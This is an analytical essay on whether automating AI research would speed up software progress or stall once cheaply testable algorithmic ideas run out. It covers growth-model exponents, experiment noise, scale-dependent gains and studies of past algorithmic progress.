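# Depletion of cheaply testable AI algorithmic ideas and the returns to automated research

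## Research effort, compute and the feedback parameter

Progress in artificial intelligence comes from companies adding computing hardware and from researchers finding better ways to use the hardware they have. The latter, called software progress, includes better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers usually measure it in doublings of efficiency. For example, a new training method that matches the previous result with half the computing power ("compute") adds one doubling.

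AI companies are trying to automate this research. An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets AI experiments with little human help, could improve the software it runs on, and the improved software would make a better researcher. Economists and AI forecasters disagree over whether this loop would keep speeding up or gradually slow down. One objection to the view that it would keep speeding up is that some ideas take far more compute to test than others. A team can test some ideas for better algorithms in an afternoon on a few chips, while others need training runs that fill a data centre for weeks. If automated researchers use up the easily tested ideas first, AI progress could speed up sharply and then stall for lack of compute to test the rest.

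### From an idea to a better algorithm

An improvement begins as a guess, for example that a different rule for adjusting a neural network's weights would let it learn more from the same text. A programmer writes the rule into the training code. The team then trains two networks on the same data with the same compute, one with the old rule and one with the new, and compares their errors on text that neither network has seen. If the new rule does better, the team repeats the comparison on larger networks, because a gain in small networks can disappear in larger ones. The company adopts the rule for its next major model only after it passes these larger tests.

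Algorithmic research needs two inputs, cognitive labour and experiment compute. Cognitive labour covers having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Experiment compute is the computing power available for test runs. Automated researchers also run on chips, but companies budget for these separately from the chips used for experiments, and a company can have plenty for one use and too few for the other.

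Automation would greatly increase research effort but leave compute roughly unchanged. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the increase in research effort. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a researcher a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, and its estimate assumes AI systems of expert quality that cost no more to run than today's.

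No company has that workforce yet. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to these figures, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August.

### The law of motion

Forecasters took their standard equation for research progress from the economics of growth. Let A be the level of software and E the research effort going into it. Then

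growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the units. The growth rate is the percentage by which software improves per month or year, so it measures the speed of progress. All the interest lies in the two exponents.

The lower lambda (λ) is, the more progress a field loses when people work in parallel. If nobody duplicated anyone else's work, λ would be 1, and doubling the effort would double the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the speed by only 1.41. Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When software improves by 1%, the speed of progress that a given effort produces falls by β percent.

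Both exponents come from a dispute over models of economic growth. Models from around 1990 implied that an economy with more researchers should have a permanently higher percentage growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that fits the record. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, later compared research to fishing in a pond with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Past discoveries also help later researchers by giving them better tools and a more advanced starting point. The parameter β is the net effect of this depletion and help. In the models that Jones criticised, β is zero, so past discoveries do not, on balance, make further growth harder.

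The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that the regular doubling of chip density known as Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers. The paper also found that research productivity was falling across the other industries, products and firms it examined, so there is little reason to expect AI algorithms to be an exception.

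The ratio of the two exponents gives the feedback parameter, r. Suppose software doubles and a company wants to keep progress at the same speed. The term A^(−β) has shrunk by a factor of 2^β, so E^λ must grow by the same factor, which means that effort must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Turned round, one doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of software:

r = λ/β

When research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. This means we can try to measure r while humans still do the research. If research effort grows by 20% a year and software efficiency by 30%, r is about 1.5.

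### Why the threshold is 1

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then brings more research effort. If the systems become twice as cheap to run, the same chips hold twice as many automated researchers, and E doubles. If the gain goes into training instead, the company gets more capable systems rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues admit that counting this as a doubling of effort is a questionable assumption. Grant it, and E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E in the law of motion gives

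growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ − β is the net feedback, the percentage change in the speed of progress when software improves by 1%. It is positive when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Software progress then accelerates even without added hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each advance still enlarges the workforce, but it makes the next advance harder by a larger proportion.

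*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the same point with a toy example instead of exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Together they complete the second doubling in a month and a half if it needs three papers, or in three months if it needs six.

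As an example, assume that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. At r = 1.5, each doubling needs 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as much work as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 1.59/2, or 79%, as long as the one before, so the second takes about 0.79 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the one before and takes 35% longer.

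| Doubling | Length at r = 1.5 (months) | Time elapsed (months) | Length at r = 0.7 (months) | Time elapsed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 0.79 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3rd | 0.63 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 8th | 0.20 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 28.2 |
| 10th | 0.13 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 53.5 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. This takes four and a half months at r = 1.5 and four and a half years at r = 0.7. At r = 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency before the end of the fifth month, so it must fail at some point before then. In practice, progress is limited by chip speed and by problems that can't be solved until others have been.

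Progress eventually stalls in the slower case, meaning that it falls below its speed before automation rather than just slowing from its peak. Forethought put the pre-automation doubling time of AI software at roughly six months. At r = 0.7 the eighth doubling takes eight months, so from about the twentieth month onward software improves more slowly than it did under human researchers. By then, software has already become 128 times more efficient.

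The ratio r determines the direction, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues work an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, both averages from published estimates, which gives an r of about 1.39 and a net feedback of 0.39. With λ at 1, the same r would give a net feedback of only 0.28. Their λ is surprising because a value above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output, when one would expect duplicated work to make it less than double. This is a reason to trust the ratio more than λ or β alone.

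### Where experiment compute enters

So far E has stood for labour alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models research effort as L^α × C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour, C is experiment compute and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. With C fixed and L rising in proportion to software, effort rises only as A^α. Progress now accelerates if αλ exceeds β, which is a harder condition to meet because α is less than 1.

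How much harder depends on α. Take the fast case from the table, with λ = 1 and β = 0.67. If labour and compute have equal weight, αλ is 0.5, and each doubling takes 12% longer than the last instead of 21% less time, so progress slows from the start. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the r for labour alone at fixed compute, which is lower than the r one would find in a field where all the inputs grow together.

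The formula also favours automation because it allows enough extra labour to make up for any shortage of compute. This is plausible while researchers can run smaller experiments instead or improve badly designed ones. It stops being plausible if the only ideas left need a test run larger than the company can afford, because adding researchers would not produce the result of that run.

### One stock of ideas, or two

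In the law of motion, all ideas form a single stock and get harder to find at a single steady rate. A tweak that a researcher can check on one chip and a new network design that needs a giant training run add to the same A and draw on the same effort. With λ and β constant, the law can produce either acceleration or deceleration after full automation, but not one followed by the other. A model of a boom followed by a stall must therefore let the feedback change.

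Forethought's model already lets r fall as software improves, by the same amount with each doubling in performance. It reaches zero at a ceiling, the best performance software could ever achieve on given hardware. A process that starts at r = 1.5 would stop accelerating a third of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings. But Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings, above the first systems that can fully automate AI research. A shortage of compute for testing ideas could limit progress much sooner, because many good ideas may remain well below the ceiling that nobody has enough compute to identify.

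Compute grew along with the research workforce throughout the years for which r can be estimated. Forethought raised the possibility that each increase in compute gave researchers a new set of easy ideas to find, and that returns would diminish much more steeply once compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues give the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of an advance that helps a lot in large training runs but only modestly in small ones. They conclude that growing compute biases estimates of r upward, and that r would be lower in a period of fixed or slowly growing compute.

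The argument about depletion turns this worry into a forecast. It has five premises:

1. Ideas differ in test cost, the compute, time and labour needed to learn with reasonable confidence whether an idea helps at the scale where developers will use it.
2. Automated researchers take the cheap ideas first.
3. The cheap stock, meaning the total software gain still to be had from ideas with low test costs, is limited.
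4. Hardware for experiments grows slowly compared with the speed at which automated researchers work through ideas.
5. Better algorithms do not make the expensive tests cheap fast enough to refill the cheap stock.

The conclusion is that software progress accelerates early, while abundant automated labour works through the cheap stock, and then stalls.

The fourth premise is the easiest to support, because new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. The fifth is the most contested. Forethought points out that if better algorithms let a researcher train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, on a laptop, then everyone with a laptop can run experiments at that size. But the same efficiency gains also enlarge the frontier systems in which an idea eventually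 has to work. If the size of the necessary test grows as fast as the frontier, better algorithms don't make that test any easier to run.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion depends on further conditions. Early acceleration requires net feedback to be positive among the cheaply testable ideas. Otherwise, automation produces a single jump in speed followed immediately by a decline, as in the r = 0.7 case. Running out of cheaply testable ideas also would not be enough to cause a stall, because the remaining ideas could arrive faster. If cheaply testable ideas supplied half of all software progress before automation, the ideas that are expensive to test would have to arrive twice as fast as before to maintain the old pace. Automated researchers might achieve this on the same hardware by choosing large experiments better, catching bugs before a run starts, and stopping runs as soon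 as the result is clear.

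## What makes an idea cheap or expensive to test

The depletion argument starts from the premise that ideas differ in test cost. Almost any idea is cheap to try in some form, so the definition has to pick out the test that would justify adopting it:

test cost = (compute per run at the smallest informative scale × number of runs) + waiting time + labour

The smallest informative scale is the size of the smallest training run whose result reliably predicts whether the idea helps at full scale. The number of runs includes those for the new method and the old one, and the extra runs needed to tune each. Waiting time is listed separately because more chips do not always shorten it. A company can run sixty experiments side by side, but it must wait for their results if the design of the next experiment depends on them.

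These items have different units, so adding them up requires a price for each, and automation changes those prices. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts and AI models choose experiments for the same eight research problems. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours, which costs $100 at the rate they assume. The average attempt cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with Claude Opus 5.5, so compute made up about 1% of the cost with the human and about a third with the model.

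Five researchers from leading AI companies, interviewed in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), said that the time it takes to write the code usually limits small experiments, whereas computing time limits large ones. Cheap automated labour should therefore lower the cost of small experiments much more than that of large ones.

The cost of testing an idea has little to do with how hard it was to think of. A mathematician may spend years on a new training rule that takes an afternoon to test. Test cost also excludes the cost of using the idea. A team can test a filter for training text on a small sample, but must run it over trillions of words to use it. Test cost doesn't measure an idea's value, since a cheap test can reveal a large gain or a tiny one.

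### How noise sets the number of runs

Two training runs with identical settings end with slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models, including sets of three that differed only in this randomness. The largest models had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and for some training datasets the standard deviation in their accuracy between such runs was as high as 2 percentage points. With that much variation, an idea that raises accuracy by one point will often appear to lower it when a single run with the idea is compared to a single run without it.

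We can work out how many runs a team needs. Call the standard deviation between runs σ and the new method's true gain δ, and suppose the team trains n networks with each method. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the team accepts the gain as real if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 above it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

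n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The table applies this to noise of 2 percentage points.

| True gain (points) | Gain divided by noise | Runs per method | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 252 | 504 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

Halving the gain from an idea quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so an idea can be expensive to test even if each run is small. If researchers find the large effects first, the remaining ideas will be more expensive to test, even if none of them needs a large run.

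Researchers can test several changes in fewer runs by switching them on and off in different combinations, so that every run gives information about all of them. This works well only if the changes do not interfere with one another, and in AI they often do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments on a group of improvements to the transformer. Multiplying their separate gains would suggest a 3.5-fold saving in compute, but the combined saving was only 1.3-fold.

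Another way to test an idea with less compute is to reduce the noise, since halving it cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on one science test ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 saved versions of billion-parameter models. Averaging scores over such versions made small runs better predictors of large ones. Magnusson and colleagues instead changed the measure from the share of correct answers to the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer. On two coding tests, this raised their accuracy at picking the better of two datasets from near chance to about 80%.

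Automated researchers will also test many ideas, so they need a stricter standard of evidence. At the 5% significance level, about 25 of every 1,000 useless ideas will look like improvements by chance. Tightening the level to 0.1% removes nearly all of these but raises the 16 in the formula to 34. A company might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a change that would be harmless even if useless. It would still need to know how large the noise is, and current models tend not to measure it carefully. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

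### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

How large a run must be to test an idea depends on how the idea's benefit changes with the size of the run. Researchers express this benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means the old algorithm needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error.

A scale-independent improvement gives the same gain in training runs of every size, so testing it at one size is enough, however small. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement grows with the size of the run. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm whose gain is 2 in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, a few seconds' work for a modern AI chip, and 1,000 in a run of 10^25.

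Some scale-dependent ideas can be tested with little compute. In experiments that Forethought cites, the transformer's gain over its predecessor, the LSTM, was about sixfold in runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold in runs of 10^17. A sixfold gain is easy to see, so the transformer is a weaker example of an advance that small experiments would miss than Chan and colleagues suggest, although the experimenters had the advantage of already knowing how to build a good one.

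A better example is the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. According to Forethought, it performs about as well as the earlier rule at 10^20 operations and at least ten times better in the largest runs. A direct comparison at 10^20 operations would have found almost no gain, despite using a hundred thousand times as much compute as the smallest transformer test. So the compute needed to test an idea depends much more on how large the gain is in small runs than on how steeply it grows afterwards.

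### The ladder of tests

Teams repeat the comparison on larger and larger networks. After testing several small sizes, they fit a curve to the results and do a large confirming run only if the extrapolated curve still shows a gain at that scale.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, used such a ladder to test optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's weights during training. Developers had long used one called AdamW, despite many claims that rivals were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The team first tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time in networks of 130 to 500 million parameters, then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. They fitted curves to the results from 12 combinations of network size and data, and used the curves to choose settings for networks of 1.2 billion parameters. To check the curves,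 they ran a full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings gave a loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text, within 0.003 of the best.

The best rival optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The team projected that Muon, a leading rival, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also found that many claimed speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied setup, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

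In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found instead that Muon and two other optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This held when they adjusted the settings to network size by rules derived for each optimiser. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished. They suspect that poorly chosen settings at larger sizes explain most of the conflicting results. Loss changes so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute. At that rate, a 1.1-fold gain lowers the loss by only about half a percent, which a slightly wrong learning rate can easily hide.

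Noticing Muon's advantage therefore took little compute, but confirming it took far more. A run at the smallest scale, with 130 million parameters and 2.6 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. The longest run with 1.2 billion parameters takes nearly 700 times as many, not counting any tuning at that size. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a variant of Muon. This shows that the method works at that size, but not how much compute it saves. Measuring the saving directly would require training a second trillion-parameter model, using AdamW instead.

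### How well small runs predict large ones

The most direct evidence concerns training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at a billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters picked the better dataset about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter models. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute.

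Some of the wrong calls are due to noise, and others occur because the datasets' ranking really does change between small and large models. The team found it hard to tell these apart. A wrong choice between two nearly equal datasets does little harm, so the 20% error rate probably overstates the harm from relying on small runs.

The choice of test also affects how reliable small experiments are. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of different models' scores on a test by the random variation within a training run. Across tests, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in how often small models ranked datasets correctly. Neither the spread nor the random variation explained much on its own.

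There is less evidence about training methods. A review of optimisers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), lists as an open question whether small experiments can reliably predict which optimiser will be best at large scale. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best learning rate can curve upwards as runs get larger, so extrapolating in a straight line from small runs can give a value that is too low.

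All of these experiments also ran far below frontier scale. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 operations. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) cite an estimate about 700,000 times as large, roughly 5 × 10^26, for frontier pretraining, the main stage of training on text. The 80% accuracy was measured over a roughly 40-fold jump in compute, so we don't know how accurate the same method would be over a 700,000-fold jump.

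### Predicting results without running them

A company could skip even the small runs if it could predict their results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas for the same research goal from conference papers and asked models which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without this training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

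The team also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, and the system was right 64.4% of the time. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen in training, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Both samples are small, and random guessing would do at least as well on the 33 comparisons about one time in twelve. The large test set is stronger evidence, although it includes only ideas that made it into a published paper. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past results matched or beat frontier models, which supports the finding that such training helps.

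Models without special training have since become useful predictors too, at least on easier tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight data science competitions. Five current models then predicted each new score without seeing the result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who always picked the idea Opus ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large effects, which are the ones a company would most want to find. The experimenters had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so the direction was probably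 easier to guess than in ordinary research, where every idea is an attempt at improvement.

Random variation limits how accurate any predictor can be. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict 1,173 scores from their research problems, given the earlier results of the same attempt. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to measure the noise. Even a perfect predictor would have had about a third of the error of someone who always repeated the last score. Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and perfect prediction.

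A compromise is to start a run and stop it early if it looks bad. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the settings, code and first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to forecast the rest. In pilot tests on pretraining runs, continuing only the run with the best forecast cut the training budget by 33.5% and 42.6%, compared with keeping the runs that were ahead at the time, and ended very close to the best result. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Wen, Hall and colleagues also found that two optimisers can swap places several times late in training as the learning rate falls, which is another reason to be cautious about stopping early.

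Predicting which ideas will work reduces the number of tests per success, although each test still costs the same. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a model judges 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones correctly. If the company tests only the ideas the model predicts will work, 27% of them will. It then needs about four tests per success instead of ten, but it discards 23% of the good ideas. The saving would be largest for ideas that need enormous runs, but none of these experiments tested predictions at that scale.

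### The definition applied to other ideas

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a chip. To test a faster one, a programmer runs the old and new kernels on matrices of the size that the full model uses, checks that the answers agree, and compares the times. This takes minutes on one chip and usually requires no training run. The overall gain may still be modest, since doubling the speed of an operation that takes 20% of training time shortens training by only 10%. A kernel that saves time by rounding numbers more coarsely needs more testing, because the errors could build up over a long training run.

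A mixture of experts is a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token, so the network can grow without a matching rise in compute. The papers Forethought cites agree that this helps but disagree on how much. One treats the gain as a constant factor of 2. Another estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and a third estimates a factor of 20 at only 10^20. In both of these estimates, the gain rises with compute. So it takes much less compute to learn that a mixture of experts helps than to learn how much it would save in a frontier model.

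In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. If the model almost never succeeds, there is almost no successful reasoning to strengthen, so a test on too small a model would wrongly suggest that the idea fails. Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive, since nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. A researcher in its 2024 interviews similarly said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings, works with GPT-3 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

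Only the starting model has to be large here, and a company pays for it once. Wen, Hall and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning behind R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost much less than pretraining. The first test of such an idea is therefore very expensive for a company without a capable model, but a company that has one can try many variants.

Data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training, can help small runs but hurt large ones. Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Filtering gave better results in short runs and small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version when trained for long enough. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text will overtake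 one common filter at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for frontier pretraining. Small tests that favour filtering are therefore right for today's models but may be wrong for later ones.

The team found this reversal using small runs. They shrank the archive along with the models, so that a billion-parameter model could go through all of its text several times. Doing the same with the full archive would require a vastly larger run. Good experimental design can thus lower the smallest scale at which a test is informative. The team observed the reversal directly in these small runs, but they got the figure of 10^30 by extrapolating a curve over many orders of magnitude.

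## How much past progress small experiments could have found

The third premise of the depletion argument is that the supply of ideas that small experiments can test is limited. Nobody can list the ideas researchers have not had yet, but the history of language models shows how much progress has come from ideas that a small experiment could have found.

Three studies of this history appear to contradict each other. One concludes that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute, and another that half of all innovations needed very little. Much of the conflict disappears when we distinguish between the compute an advance's inventors used, the smallest run that shows its benefit, and the size of run at which the benefit becomes large.

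### One large advance and many small ones

An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but it did not show which ideas produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much individual innovations contributed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss.

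Most components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. AdamW gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17. The choice among three learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

These experiments also produced the earlier finding that four changes to the transformer together saved a factor of 1.3 instead of the expected 3.5. Including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Comparing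 individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together save a factor of 2.7. Either way, ideas that can be tested in small experiments offer less total progress than their individual results would suggest.

The team then tested whether gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

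loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If the new method has a larger exponent, α′, then setting the two losses equal gives

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(1 − α/α′)

When two methods have equal scaling exponents, the gain from switching between them is the same at every scale. This was roughly true of AdamW, and of the four later changes taken together, but not of the transformer. The sixfold and 28-fold gains given earlier imply that the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 2017 compute levels, the gain is 91-fold in the first version of the paper and 77-fold in the revised version, which also raises the gain in the smallest runs to 7.9-fold.

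The team multiplied these gains along the path that notable models had followed, with compute growing about fourfold a year. The first version gave a total gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. Forethought points out that the same ideas would have given only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. That is 7.3 doublings instead of 14.4, or a doubling every thirteen months instead of every seven.

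The transformer accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. The paper estimates that the scale-independent changes contributed a combined factor of 2.6, which leaves a factor of about 60 for the transformer at that size. The 2.6 amounts to 1.4 doublings in eight years, and one of those doublings is an allowance for mixture of experts taken from other papers.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer run took about 10^17 operations, while the typical notable model of 2023 used 1.3 × 10^22. Nobody trains LSTMs at that size, so the curve can't be checked there. For 2017 to 2023, the first version gave a total of 6,930 and the revised version gives 3,360. The revised total is the product of a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule, and about 2.6 from the rest.

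The 155-fold figure measures how much the known ideas help someone whose largest training run is 10^18 operations. Someone experimenting at that size could have found much more progress, because an advance found in a small run can be used in a large one. In the team's own experiments, runs of 10^17 operations, which take one modern chip a few minutes, were enough to show both that the transformer is better and that its lead grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the first version that limits on compute would make scale-dependent advances harder to discover. That may be true of an idea whose gain is near 1 at small scale, such as the Chinchilla rule, but it is not true of the transformer.

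Small-scale progress since 2018 may also exceed 1.4 doublings, because the ablations kept the training text fixed and counted operations rather than running time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves about 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings in seven years, for software. Its rough guess is eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from faster code.

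GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of nanochat's hundredfold gain over it comes from the switch away from LSTMs. The tests favour nanochat, whose training text was selected for educational value, but a gain this large in a $73 run is still hard to reconcile with the view that hardly anything since the transformer has helped small models.

### How much mixture of experts adds

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models and took their constant gain of 2 from published comparisons. The estimate of 7 at 10^22 operations, mentioned earlier, has more direct support.

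Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They found that the gain from using a mixture of experts instead of an ordinary ("dense") transformer rises as a power of the compute, and also rises as the network uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations for a network that uses about 3% of its experts. To check this, they trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them used for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

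Other estimates differ widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the example of a 40% saving at 10^20 operations, a gain of 1.7, far below the earlier estimate of 20 for the same compute. A 2022 study concluded that experts help only up to a certain model size, so the gain would disappear at scale. It trained every model on a fixed amount of data, which may explain the result. The formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted imply that at 10^22 operations the best mixture of experts is trained on about 1.8 times as much text as the best dense model, so training both on the same amount puts the mixture at a disadvantage. The theory is also unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constant rather than its exponent, in which case the gain would not grow with scale.

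Replacing 2 with 7 in the revised total for 2023 raises the total from 3,360 to about 12,000 and the share of doublings that comes from scale-dependent advances from 88% to 97%. The 7 is a generous figure for mixture of experts in 2023, since it comes from a 2025 recipe.

### The Chicago study and the objection to it

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, is the study least favourable to small experiments. It divides advances into compute-independent (its term for scale-independent) and compute-dependent. Compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at low compute, but help a lot at high compute.

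The team classed the transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention skips most of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention reduces the memory that the step needs. The team estimated the gains from published results. In the paper that introduced the transformer, for example, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations matched a competing model trained with 7.7 × 10^19. From this and a similar comparison between larger models, the team estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer. They estimated gains of about 7 for mixture of experts and 5 to 7 for sparse attention. They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with three compute-independent improvements, which together gave a gain of 3.5.

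*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) presents the results in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Josephson, who co-wrote the study, argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances, but that percentage is hard to reconstruct. If we multiply the study's estimates and measure the gain in doublings, compute-independent improvements supply about 15% of it.

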